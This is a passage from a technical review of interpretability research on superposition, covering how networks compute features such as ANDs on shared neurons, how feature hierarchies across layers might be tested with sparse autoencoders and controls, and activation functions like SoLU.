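Here Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of the directions of features i and j in the first representation, and G′ᵢⱼ is their inner product in the second. Two representations of the same features can therefore have a low score if the feature directions overlap differently in each.

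If two representations give the same n features independent random directions in m dimensions, their expected score is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, that is only about 0.09. If the representations share only a fraction u of their features, the expected score is about u × m/(m + n). Two 500-dimensional representations that share half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, nearly twice as high as the 100-dimensional pair that shares all of them. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that pairs with fewer shared features can score higher.

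The scores can be low even when no information is missing. In simulations with sufficiently sparse features, comparing SAE latents instead of raw activations restored most of the similarity. In most comparisons of image models from the DINO and CLIP families, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence of superposition, because the researchers had trained each pair of SAEs jointly, partly to rebuild the other model's activations.

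Liu and colleagues compared separate networks, and the estimate of m/(m + n) doesn't carry over to the layers of one transformer. The residual stream preserves some directions, so the layers' directions are not independent. The formula with G and G′ still applies under its other assumptions. If a layer rotated all feature directions together, their inner products would stay the same and the score would be 1, although comparing individual directions would find few matches. If the layer changed the angles between the directions, the score would fall even if every feature persisted.

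The similarity score would also fall if later layers represented objects instead of edges. A low score between an early layer and a late one could therefore reflect a change in how abstract the features are, a change in how they overlap, or both. In Pythia-70M, for example, the second MLP could look unlike its neighbours partly because it packs its features more tightly.

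## How does a network compute abstract features from superposed simpler ones?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example of a network building a complex feature from parts, a car detector in InceptionV1. Neurons in mixed4b, the seventh of the network's twelve layers, detect parts such as wheels and windows. A neuron in the next layer, mixed4c, detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. This car neuron feeds several neurons in the following layer, mixed4d, that mainly detect dogs, and mixed4d has no dedicated car neuron.

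Olah and colleagues think this arrangement saves neurons, and that it works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. To see how a later layer could recover the car, suppose that three neurons each respond to a different dog feature, and that a car activates all three. If their activations are y₁, y₂ and y₃, a later neuron can compute

ReLU(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 2)

This is 1 for a car and 0 for any one or two of the dog features, so three neurons represent four features. A false detection occurs only when all three dog features are present, because the activations are then the same as for a car.

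Olah and colleagues inferred their account from the weights and report no test of whether later layers recover the car feature. If they are right, the network computes the car feature in its own neuron and only then stores it in superposition across the dog neurons. A network could save many more neurons if it also used shared neurons to compute features.

### Many gates on few neurons

Most of the toy models described so far only store features. They compress a list of values and then rebuild the same list. Computing a new feature means producing a value that wasn't in the list, such as "wheels below windows".

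Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which a network had to compute the absolute value of each input feature with fewer neurons than features. Without sharing, each feature would need two ReLUs, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared its neurons between them. Some neurons wrongly excited unrelated outputs, but others pushed those outputs below zero, and a final ReLU set these negative values to zero.

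The theory mostly concerns a simpler task, the logical AND of two on-off features. One neuron can compute it:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The logical AND of two features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n features, so a layer with one neuron per pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons that receive both features.

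For example, take 50,000 neurons and let each feature connect to each neuron with a probability of 2%. About 50,000 × 0.02² = 20 neurons then receive any given pair. If five features are on, the average reading for a pair depends on how many of its members are among them:

| Members of the pair that are on | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.004 |
| One | 0.08 |
| Both | 1.06 |

The small excesses come from interference by other active features in the same subsets. For example, when one member is on, each of the other four active features has a 2% probability of reaching a given neuron, which adds 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 on average. For a typical pair, a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the cases.

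This layer computes 499,500 ANDs with a tenth as many neurons. With 10,000 features there would be about 50 million pairs, but the average readings would be the same because they depend on the number of active features, not the total. More pairs only increase the chance of an unlucky set of connections, so the required number of neurons grows slowly.

### Upper and lower bounds on width

Hänni and colleagues prove versions of this result for on-off features of which at most a fixed number k are active. They require each AND to have its own weighted sum of neurons that is within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. If each input feature has its own coordinate, a width of order log⁸n/ε² is enough. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, as we would expect inside a network, the width rises to about √n/ε², ignoring logarithms. (The paper's abstract gives the larger n^(2/3), which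 matches its result for deep networks.)

These bounds describe how the width grows when n is very large, and they are of little use for layers of practical size. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸n is already about 25 billion for a million features.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also proves a lower bound, for a more demanding task. One architecture must be able to compute any ordering of N chosen ANDs, depending on how its weights are set, rather than every pair. There are N! orderings, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. A network with two square weight matrices and eight bits per weight would need a width of at least about 1,075.

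In general, this argument gives a minimum of order N log N parameters. If the depth and the precision of the weights are fixed, the width must be at least of order √(N log N). The bound holds even if the network errs on a fixed fraction of a specified set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly achieves this bound. According to Shi and colleagues, its width is of order √N log N and it gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required size by about k2ᵏ log n.

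The results of the two papers are compatible, even though the layer described by Hänni and colleagues is narrower than the lower bound. With n inputs there are about N = n²/2 pairs, so its √n neurons amount to roughly N^(1/4). The layer always computes the same thing, so its weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Weighted sums of the neurons select the pairs later, and the layer's width doesn't include the storage those sums need.

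A trained network is probably closer to the setting of Adler and Shavit, because it has to select a few useful combinations from a huge number of useless ones. Under their assumptions, an architecture of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features chosen in this way, but the same width could store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. A layer may therefore be able to carry far more features than it can add. This limit wouldn't apply to every set of features, since a function with a regular structure can need far fewer weights.

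### How errors build up and how thresholds remove them

Computing an abstract feature usually takes several steps. A single layer can sometimes do them all, because a neuron with a bias of −(r − 1) computes the AND of r inputs. But in Hänni and colleagues' construction, the width of such a layer grows exponentially with the number of steps it replaces. Spreading the steps over several layers takes fewer neurons but lets errors accumulate.

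Suppose each reading may be wrong by up to ε. A feature that is on may read 1 + ε, and one that is off may read ε. Their AND should be 0, but the neuron computes

ReLU((1 + ε) + ε − 1) = 2ε

In the worst case, the error doubles at every step. An initial error of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after five steps and 0.64 after six, which is too large for a threshold of 0.5 to work. Each layer also adds its own interference.

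A threshold can prevent this build-up by removing small errors before they grow. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* analyses the simplest version, a small negative bias followed by a ReLU. If absent features never read more than 0.1, a bias of −0.1 brings all those readings to zero or below, and the ReLU sets them to exactly zero. But the bias also lowers the readings of present features, so one that reads 0.9 instead of 1 falls to 0.8 and its error grows. Removing errors on both sides takes two ReLUs:

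3 × [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

This function is 0 for every x below 1/3 and 1 for every x above 2/3, so it corrects any error smaller than 1/3.

Applying it to every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition. Hänni and colleagues therefore round the neurons instead of the features:

1. Give each feature a random set of neurons, with a random sign of +1 or −1 for each neuron.
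2. Read every feature approximately, and add its pattern of signs to its neurons in proportion to the reading.
3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase built from a few ReLUs.
4. Read each feature in the next layer by averaging its neurons, after reversing the signs of those where its sign is −1.

If few features are active, most neurons' totals should be exactly −1, 0 or 1, and rounding restores those values. Two active features sometimes share a neuron and cancel there, but each feature still has many other neurons.

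The method stops working when too many features connect to each neuron. With m neurons and a fixed number of active features, about n/√m features connect to each one. Suppose each feature's reading has an error of about 1/√m. Since the signs are random, the errors in one neuron's total partly cancel and typically add up to

(1/√m) × √(n/√m) = √n/m^(3/4)

This has to stay well below 1/3, so n can be at most of order m^1.5. A correction layer with 10,000 neurons could therefore handle fewer than a million features, and probably far fewer once the logarithms are included.

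Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to make a network that emulates a deep logical circuit. If each stage of the circuit has n features, the network needs a width of about n^(2/3)k² and twice as many layers as the circuit has stages. It works on all but a negligible fraction of allowed inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit avoid the build-up of error differently, with a network that recovers the on-off values exactly at each stage and encodes them again for the next.

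Requiring at most k features to be active at *every* stage is a strong condition. Combinations that share members tend to be active together, so more than k features could be active at a late stage even if the input was sparse.

Readings also need a clear gap between "on" and "off". Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be linearly separable, meaning a boundary divides their "on" cases from their "off" cases, while no single MLP layer makes their AND linearly separable. This happens when some cases lie arbitrarily close to the boundaries. So even if linear probes classify two simple features perfectly, the next layer may be unable to combine them.

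Some evidence suggests that real models correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 small, regions around an activation vector in which small changes hardly affect the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. When researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model switched abruptly between the two, which looks similar. But a model would also behave like this if it just had to pick one meaning of an ambiguous word.

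### Do trained toy models compute in superposition?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Researchers have tested this in experiments on "compressed computation", with conflicting results that Shi and colleagues review.

Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. A network that used each neuron for only one feature could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Their network had a lower loss than this, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

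Bhagat and colleagues disputed this interpretation. The original network received its inputs through a fixed random embedding and had a connection that bypassed the neurons. They showed that these two components changed the task. In effect, the network had to produce

ReLU(f) + Mf

where f is the list of features and M is a matrix that mixes them. The matrix comes from the overlaps between the embedding's random directions. When they set M to zero, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared, even in a network that had already been trained with mixing. The network had apparently lowered its loss by fitting part of the mixing, not by computing extra ReLUs. They didn't fully explain how it did so, and their curves come from single runs.

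Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixing and varied the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half of the features and ignored the others. With higher powers of the error, it handled all of them about equally well. Higher powers favour sharing because they penalise one large error more than several small ones. For example, four errors of 0.5 give the same total loss as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power.

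With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test this code, the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another feature. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. This result is good evidence of computation in superposition, although the outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct size.

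So the original result probably wasn't computation in superposition, but a similar network can learn it under a different loss. Both experiments used a task in which each output depends on a single input, which is simpler than combining parts into a whole.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the pairwise AND task without first putting the inputs into superposition, so the only bottleneck is the number of neurons. The circuits it describes are dense, unlike the sparse random connections in the first construction above. Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sparse AND formulas and found that patterns in the signs of the weights route inputs to particular outputs. Training can therefore produce shared circuits for ANDs, but they need not resemble the ones in the proofs.

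### What random layers compute

Computation in superposition is harder to detect in a large trained model. If a probe can read the AND of two features from a layer's output, that doesn't show that the model learned to compute it, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide untrained layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each neuron has a weight of +1 or −1 for each of two features. Take the average output of the neurons with equal signs and subtract the average output of those with opposite signs:

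- If both features are on, neurons with equal signs output 2 or 0, an average of 1, and those with opposite signs output 0. The difference is 1.
- If only one is on, both groups output 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the difference is 0.
- If neither is on, every neuron outputs 0.

The difference is therefore the AND, although nobody designed the layer to compute it. In a wide layer, interference from other features largely averages out. A successful probe for "wheel and window" thus doesn't show that the model learned this combination or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's observation that probes on language models can find the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts.

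### Circuits in vision transformers

Researchers can avoid this problem by tracing which features influence the model's output. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues did this with the latents they had annotated. For each image, they built a circuit backwards from the output:

1. In the last layer, select the latents with the greatest influence on the score of the target class.
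2. In the layer before it, select the latents with the greatest influence on that score through those already selected.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

They estimated influence from gradients, after correcting for the noise these tend to have in vision transformers. They averaged each latent's activation over all the patches in the image.

To check a circuit, they kept its latents and replaced all others with their median activations over the dataset. They then calculated

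faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with no latents) / (score of the full model − score with no latents)

Here the score is the model's output for the target class minus its average output over all classes, and "no latents" means that every latent is set to its median value. If the full model scores 10, the circuit with no latents scores 2 and the selected circuit scores 9, the faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%.

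A circuit can also score higher than the full model, for example if it leaves out latents that count against the class. A circuit with a score of 11 would have a faithfulness of 112.5%. Kim and colleagues clipped such values to 100% and negative ones to zero. They then calculated the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so the published figures summarise many sizes. Clipping prevents an overshoot at one size from offsetting a shortfall at another. But it also treats a circuit at 130% as perfectly faithful, although that circuit reproduces the model no better than one at 70%.

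The results, for 1,500 ImageNet images, were:

| Circuit | Supervised model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

In all three models, the selected latents account for most of the class score, and for much more of it than selected neurons do. But these results depend heavily on the gradient correction, without which the figures for latents were 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%.

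Faithfulness depends only on the final score, so high faithfulness doesn't show that the links within a circuit are right. To test the links, Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's latents at one layer and measured the effect on its latents in later layers. The later latents' activation fell by about 54% on average in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The links are at least partly causal, but almost half of the later activation didn't depend on the removed latents.

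These circuits don't show computation in superposition. Each link summarises how much one latent influences another in the next layer, but leaves out the attention and MLP neurons between them. A model with a separate neuron for every feature could produce the same circuit as one that computes many features on shared neurons.

### Two-step answers and word pairs in language models

In the clearest chain of features described so far in a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an intermediate "spider" concept to work out an animal's number of legs. Swapping that concept for "ant" changed the answer, but that result doesn't show which neurons computed "spider" from the words in the question, or whether those neurons also computed other concepts.

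The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia are closer to the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Recognising a two-word phrase is an AND of two tokens in successive positions, and the sum of three individually unreliable neurons was enough to recognise this one. A later layer in the construction also reads a pair by summing neurons that are unreliable individually.

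The match isn't complete, because Hänni and colleagues expect a network that relies heavily on superposition to spread each feature over many more than three neurons. The researchers also chose the sum themselves, so its accuracy doesn't show that later layers of Pythia add up the same neurons.

The evidence from Pythia also concerns phrases, which are closely tied to the literal text. The car detector is still the most detailed example of a more abstract feature, and in that case the network appears to have computed the feature in a dedicated neuron before putting it into superposition.

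## How can a network's hierarchy and its superposition be tested together?

Most of the studies so far measured either the level of a network's features or the amount of superposition, usually in different models. Even measuring both in the same layer may not show which features are in superposition. Suppose a late layer has 100 dimensions, where 50 abstract features have a dimension each and 500 word-level features share the other 50. Measuring level would reveal abstract features in this layer, and measuring the amount of superposition would give 5.5 features per dimension. Both results would be correct, but none of the abstract features would be in superposition.

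The combined claim is that, in the same network, the level of the features rises with depth, the amount of superposition changes with depth, and features overlap mostly with others of their own level. Testing it requires scoring each feature's level and measuring the overlaps between those same features.

### Data with a known hierarchy

With artificial data, researchers choose the hierarchy themselves, so they don't have to judge a feature's level from examples. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates inputs from a class label. The model replaces the label with a short group of high-level symbols, then replaces each of those with a group of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. Each symbol has several possible replacements, which the researchers call synonyms because they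 stand for the same symbol one level up.

One of their tasks had eight classes, three levels and eight symbols per level. Each symbol could become any of eight different pairs, which gives 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs of eight symbols each. Deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from roughly 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. To see how they did it, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms at level l and measured the effect on layer k:

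S(k, l) = E‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(x′)‖² / E‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(y)‖²

Here x′ is the input x with its level-l synonyms swapped, and y is an unrelated input. A value of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer as much as replacing the whole input, and 0 means that the swap does not change the layer. After training on enough data, the second layer was unaffected by swaps at level 1, the third by swaps at levels 1 and 2, and the fourth by swaps at all three levels. This is clear evidence that level rises with depth, in both extent and abstraction.

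The study didn't measure superposition. The effective dimension of the activations fell with depth, but that doesn't show how many features share those dimensions. The networks also had little need for superposition, because the researchers made the layers so wide that widening them further didn't improve accuracy.

A modified version of the task above could test both properties, but it would need narrow layers and vocabularies of different sizes. In the original task, every symbol appears at a given position one time in eight, whatever its level, so rarity can't make the layers pack their features differently. With two synonyms per symbol instead of eight, the rules allow up to 32 symbols at the second level, each appearing at a given position about one time in 32. However, only one symbol can occupy a position at a time, so this design couldn't separate the effects of rarity and mutual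 exclusion.

A hierarchy in the data also doesn't guarantee one across the layers. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on hierarchical grammars and varied their sparsity, which here is a property of the grammar's rules, not of how rarely a feature is active. The models learned dense grammars one level at a time and sparse ones in a single step. In preliminary experiments, one attention layer was enough for very sparse grammars, while grammars closer to the boundary between the two regimes needed a second.

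In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) built a toy language in which three "letters" form a "word", three words form a "sentence", and so on for four levels, or 81 letters. They trained a four-layer network to classify these sequences. They gave every layer the same range of memory lengths instead of assigning longer memories to later layers.

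They then shuffled the input at different scales, from single letters to long stretches, and put each layer's outputs back in the original order. If a layer depends only on short stretches, shuffling long ones should hardly affect it. They defined a layer's window as the scale at which the similarity to its original activity fell to half. The window grew from about 1.2 letters (3^0.2) in the first layer to about 113 letters (3^4.3) in the fourth.

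This measures extent directly, though stacking layers with memory would lengthen the window somewhat even without training. It can't provide much evidence about superposition, because the architecture keeps a separate memory for each feature. In the recurrent version of the network, Sarkar and Howard explicitly assume that the features are orthogonal.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) comes closer to a combined test. It trained two-layer transformers on sentences from an English-like grammar and trained SAEs on their activations. But it used only the middle of the residual stream, so it doesn't compare layers.

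### Known features for testing dictionaries

Artificial data can also be generated without a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations directly from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four levels. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together.

No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The best design scored about 0.88 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the correct labels. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the features that sparse coding could recover in principle and those that SAEs find.

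The benchmark sets the amount of superposition in advance, so it can't show how a network would arrange a hierarchy, but it is useful for checking a method. Its feature directions start out random and don't depend on a feature's level, so the true overlap within levels is about the same as the overlap between them. If an SAE's latents overlap more within levels than between them, the SAE or the scoring method must have created the difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data to check whether common SAE scores reflect true quality.

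An SAE can also reconstruct its input well while being biased towards broad features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features of widely varying frequency in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. A narrow category can't be more frequent than the broad category that contains it, so an SAE with this bias would tend to miss children more often than parents.

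### A proposed procedure for trained models

No published study appears to have run the combined test on a trained model. The following procedure is a proposal that puts together methods from several studies:

1. Choose sites of the same kind and width, such as the MLP output of every layer.
2. Train SAEs of the same design and dictionary size at each site, match their reconstruction error, and repeat with several random starting points.
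3. Score each latent for extent, invariance and breadth.
4. Estimate the amount of superposition at each site, for example with effective features per dimension.
5. Calculate the overlap between latents within each level and between levels.
6. Remove or change latents and measure the effect on the model.
7. Repeat the measurements on the controls described below.

Measuring the residual stream as well as the MLP outputs would show whether a late layer's low-level features are new or inherited.

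Matching the reconstruction error usually requires more active latents at some sites than at others, which can introduce another error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features, even when the true features are perpendicular. Parents and children are always correlated, so this mixing could make levels seem to overlap when they don't. A pattern is more convincing if it persists when the number of active latents changes.

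Training from different starting points shows which latents are reproducible. Discarding the others seems sensible, as long as the share removed at each layer is also reported. In the clinical model of Sainsbury and colleagues, latents became less reproducible with depth, so this filter could remove more latents from late layers than from early ones.

#### Scoring the level of a latent

Extent is the easiest to score. An experimenter can shorten the text before a token on which the latent is active and find the fewest tokens that preserve at least half of its activation. A latent for a single word should need one or two tokens, while one for a topic may need dozens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly distinguishes high-level variables, which don't depend on the particular token, from low-level ones, which do. A second measure could be how long a latent stays active across neighbouring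 tokens.

Invariance is a measure of abstraction. The synonym test of Cagnetta and colleagues covers a whole layer, but it can be adapted to a single latent with activation zᵢ:

invariance = 1 − E[(zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(x′))²] / E[(zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(y))²]

Now x′ is a paraphrase or translation of the text x, and y is an unrelated text. When a binary latent is on for 1% of texts, two unrelated texts differ in whether it is on about 2% of the time. If paraphrasing turns the latent off in a fifth of the texts where it was on, and turns it on in equally many others, then x and x′ differ 0.4% of the time. The invariance is therefore about 0.8.

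A latent's breadth could be measured by the entropy of the tokens or categories on which it is active, but the choice of summary matters a great deal. Sainsbury and colleagues report that, in the clinical model, the share of latents confined to one category of medical event fell from 85% at the input to 4% at point 6. But the average entropy rose only from 0.06 to 0.43, equivalent to going from about 1.1 equally used categories to 1.5. The fall in the share suggests that almost every latent became broad, while the small rise in entropy suggests that most still concentrate on one category.

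A latent that mixes unrelated tokens also has high entropy, although it doesn't represent a broad concept. The rubric in *Beyond Token Scale* could help identify such latents, since it has a separate level for those whose examples have no common rule. Because the scores for extent, invariance and breadth can give conflicting results, running the whole test once for each score is better than averaging them.

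#### The overlap matrix

After sorting the latents into levels by one of these scores, calculate the average squared overlap for each pair of levels a and b:

O(a, b) = m × average of ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩², over latents i at level a and j at level b, with i ≠ j

Here m is the number of dimensions and dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Independent random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which makes O equal to 1. If latents overlap more within a level than across levels, O(a, a) and O(b, b) should be larger than O(a, b).

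Unfortunately, almost any meaningful way of grouping latents would produce this pattern. Let Mₐ be the average of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ over the latents at level a. If each level has many more latents than there are dimensions, then to a good approximation

O(a, a) + O(b, b) − 2O(a, b) = m × (the sum of the squared entries of Mₐ − M_b)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the average overlap within the two levels is at least as large as the overlap between them. It is larger if the levels' directions are distributed differently at all. Grouping latents by language or by frequency would probably also show more overlap within groups than between them. The important test is whether grouping by level gives a larger difference than these other groupings do.

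If overlap between features seems to depend on level, the most likely alternative explanation is that the features have related subjects. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives an example in which features for a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for coins, but the two sets don't interfere with each other. This produces blocks of high overlap that are unrelated to level. The test should therefore compare pairs of latents that are equally related in subject and active together equally often. It should also list parent-child pairs separately, because feature absorption can make their directions overlap even if the network's own features don't.

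#### Do the latents matter to the model?

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, and the stronger claims require an intervention. In a test of hierarchy, the effect of removing a latent should match its level of abstraction. Removing an abstract latent should change the model's output similarly for a sentence and its translation, while removing a word-level latent should affect the output only for particular wordings. Removing random latents with similar activation provides a baseline.

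A second intervention could test the overlap itself by adding one latent's direction to the activations and checking whether the model behaves as if an overlapping feature were slightly present too. If it doesn't, later layers may be filtering out the interference. The overlap could also be useful, as it was in the word experiment of Prieto and colleagues, so a large value in the matrix doesn't necessarily harm the network.

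### Controls

#### An untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted which tokens activate it. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Reconstruction was often similar too. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, the descriptions predicted activations barely better than chance.

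The result is less surprising given that a random network still represents each token consistently, so an SAE can find latents for single tokens, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in level. The entropy of the tokens that activate a latent rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. But entropy was also high at every depth for the noise inputs, which confirms that it can't measure level by itself.

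Untrained layers can also appear to have superposition. If the activations are a sum of feature directions, multiplying them by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features in new directions. In toy experiments, passing data through a random MLP made the data easier to reconstruct from a few latents. A rise in the number of effective features with depth therefore counts as learned only if it exceeds the rise in an untrained copy. Two copies would be useful, one with every weight randomised and one that keeps the trained embeddings, which would isolate what the later layers learned.

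#### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the level labels among the latents of one layer removes any link between level and overlap. Shuffling the order of the layers removes any trend with depth. Six layers have 720 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 720 chance of producing a score that rises at every step. With three layers the chance is 1 in 6, which is too high for a rising score to be convincing.

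Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so even a score that drifts at random can show a smooth trend across layers. Testing several independently trained models would guard against this better than testing more layers of one model.

#### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also trained restricted SAEs on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One kind had decoder directions fixed at random values. In another, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third had fixed random encoder weights. In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. Reconstruction differed more, at 0.79 against 0.85.

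The limit of 0.8 still allows considerable learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction, which is a large overlap in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Completely fixed directions are therefore a cleaner control for the overlap matrix.

Two latents with similar directions tend to be active on similar inputs, so the test will often give them similar level scores. This alone could make latents of the same level overlap more than latents of different levels. The test therefore needs a control, such as an SAE with fixed random directions. This SAE has no learned geometry, so any excess overlap within its levels would show the size of the bias.

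### Two invented results

The numbers in this table are invented to show how two models could look the same in separate studies of level and amount but differ in the combined test. "Overlap within levels" is the average of O(a, a) and O(b, b). The last row gives the largest ratio of within-group to between-group overlap in any control, including random directions and other groupings of the latents.

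| Invented measurement | Model A, early layer | Model A, late layer | Model B, early layer | Model B, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level latents | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| High-level latents, untrained copy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Effective features per dimension | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Effective features per dimension, untrained copy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Overlap within levels | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
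| Overlap between levels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest ratio in the controls | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In Model A, both the level of the latents and the number of effective features rise with depth, and neither rises in the untrained copy. Latents at the same level overlap 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as latents at different levels, a ratio well above that in the controls. If these differences held across repeated runs and the interventions worked, Model A would support the combined claim.

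Model B also has a learned rise in level. But effective features increase just as much in its untrained copy, so the architecture could account for the increase. Model B's latents overlap slightly more within levels than between them (a ratio of about 1.08), but no more than in the controls. These results count against the combined claim, although measuring level alone would have shown a clear hierarchy.

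If Model A's word-level latents overlapped heavily while its abstract ones were nearly perpendicular, its average could be high even though the abstract features weren't in superposition, as in the layer with 50 abstract features. A test therefore needs to report O(a, a) and O(b, b) separately to show any difference between the levels.

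## Can training or architecture encourage a hierarchy of features?

Most of the methods so far take a trained network as it is. Researchers have also tried to change how a network arranges its features, usually to make it easier to interpret. These attempts can have different aims:

- less superposition, so that fewer features share dimensions
- a clearer progression, so that early layers hold mostly low-level features and later layers mostly high-level ones
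- a hierarchical dictionary, such as a Matryoshka SAE, fitted afterwards to an unchanged network

Only the first two change the network. Most of the work is on the first, and much of it measures success by whether single neurons respond to single features. This test is imperfect because neurons can become more or less polysemantic without any change in superposition.

### Activation functions that favour single neurons

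In a standard transformer, the output of an MLP neuron depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in a layer compete by using a new activation function, SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), summing over every neuron j

Suppose a layer has four neurons and two features. One feature gives the neurons the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0), and the other gives them (1, 1, 1, 1). Both vectors have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has length ½. The output for the feature with its own neuron is therefore almost three times as long as the output for the feature spread over all four.

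In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in standard ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered this loss by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. But this also enlarges the spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk. They suspect that some superposition survives in these small activations, so SoLU may make some features easier to interpret while hiding others.

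SoLU made some features interpretable in every layer. Early neurons often joined tokens into meaningful units, middle neurons responded to more abstract concepts, and late neurons turned concepts back into tokens. Other methods show a similar rise and fall in abstraction in standard models, so SoLU may only have made an existing progression easier to see.

### Why sparse activations are not enough

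*Towards Monosemanticity*, a later Anthropic paper (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes models with the most extreme form of this competition, in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines the next token. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The neuron has two options:

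- If it fires only on A, the model is certain when A is present and otherwise has to guess between three tokens. The loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If it fires on A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron is better because, in this example, a neuron lowers the loss by exactly the entropy of its on-off state, which is highest when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron for one rare feature is nearly always off, so it gives little information. If B, C and D stay equally common, a neuron for A alone is better only when A is present more than 40% of the time.

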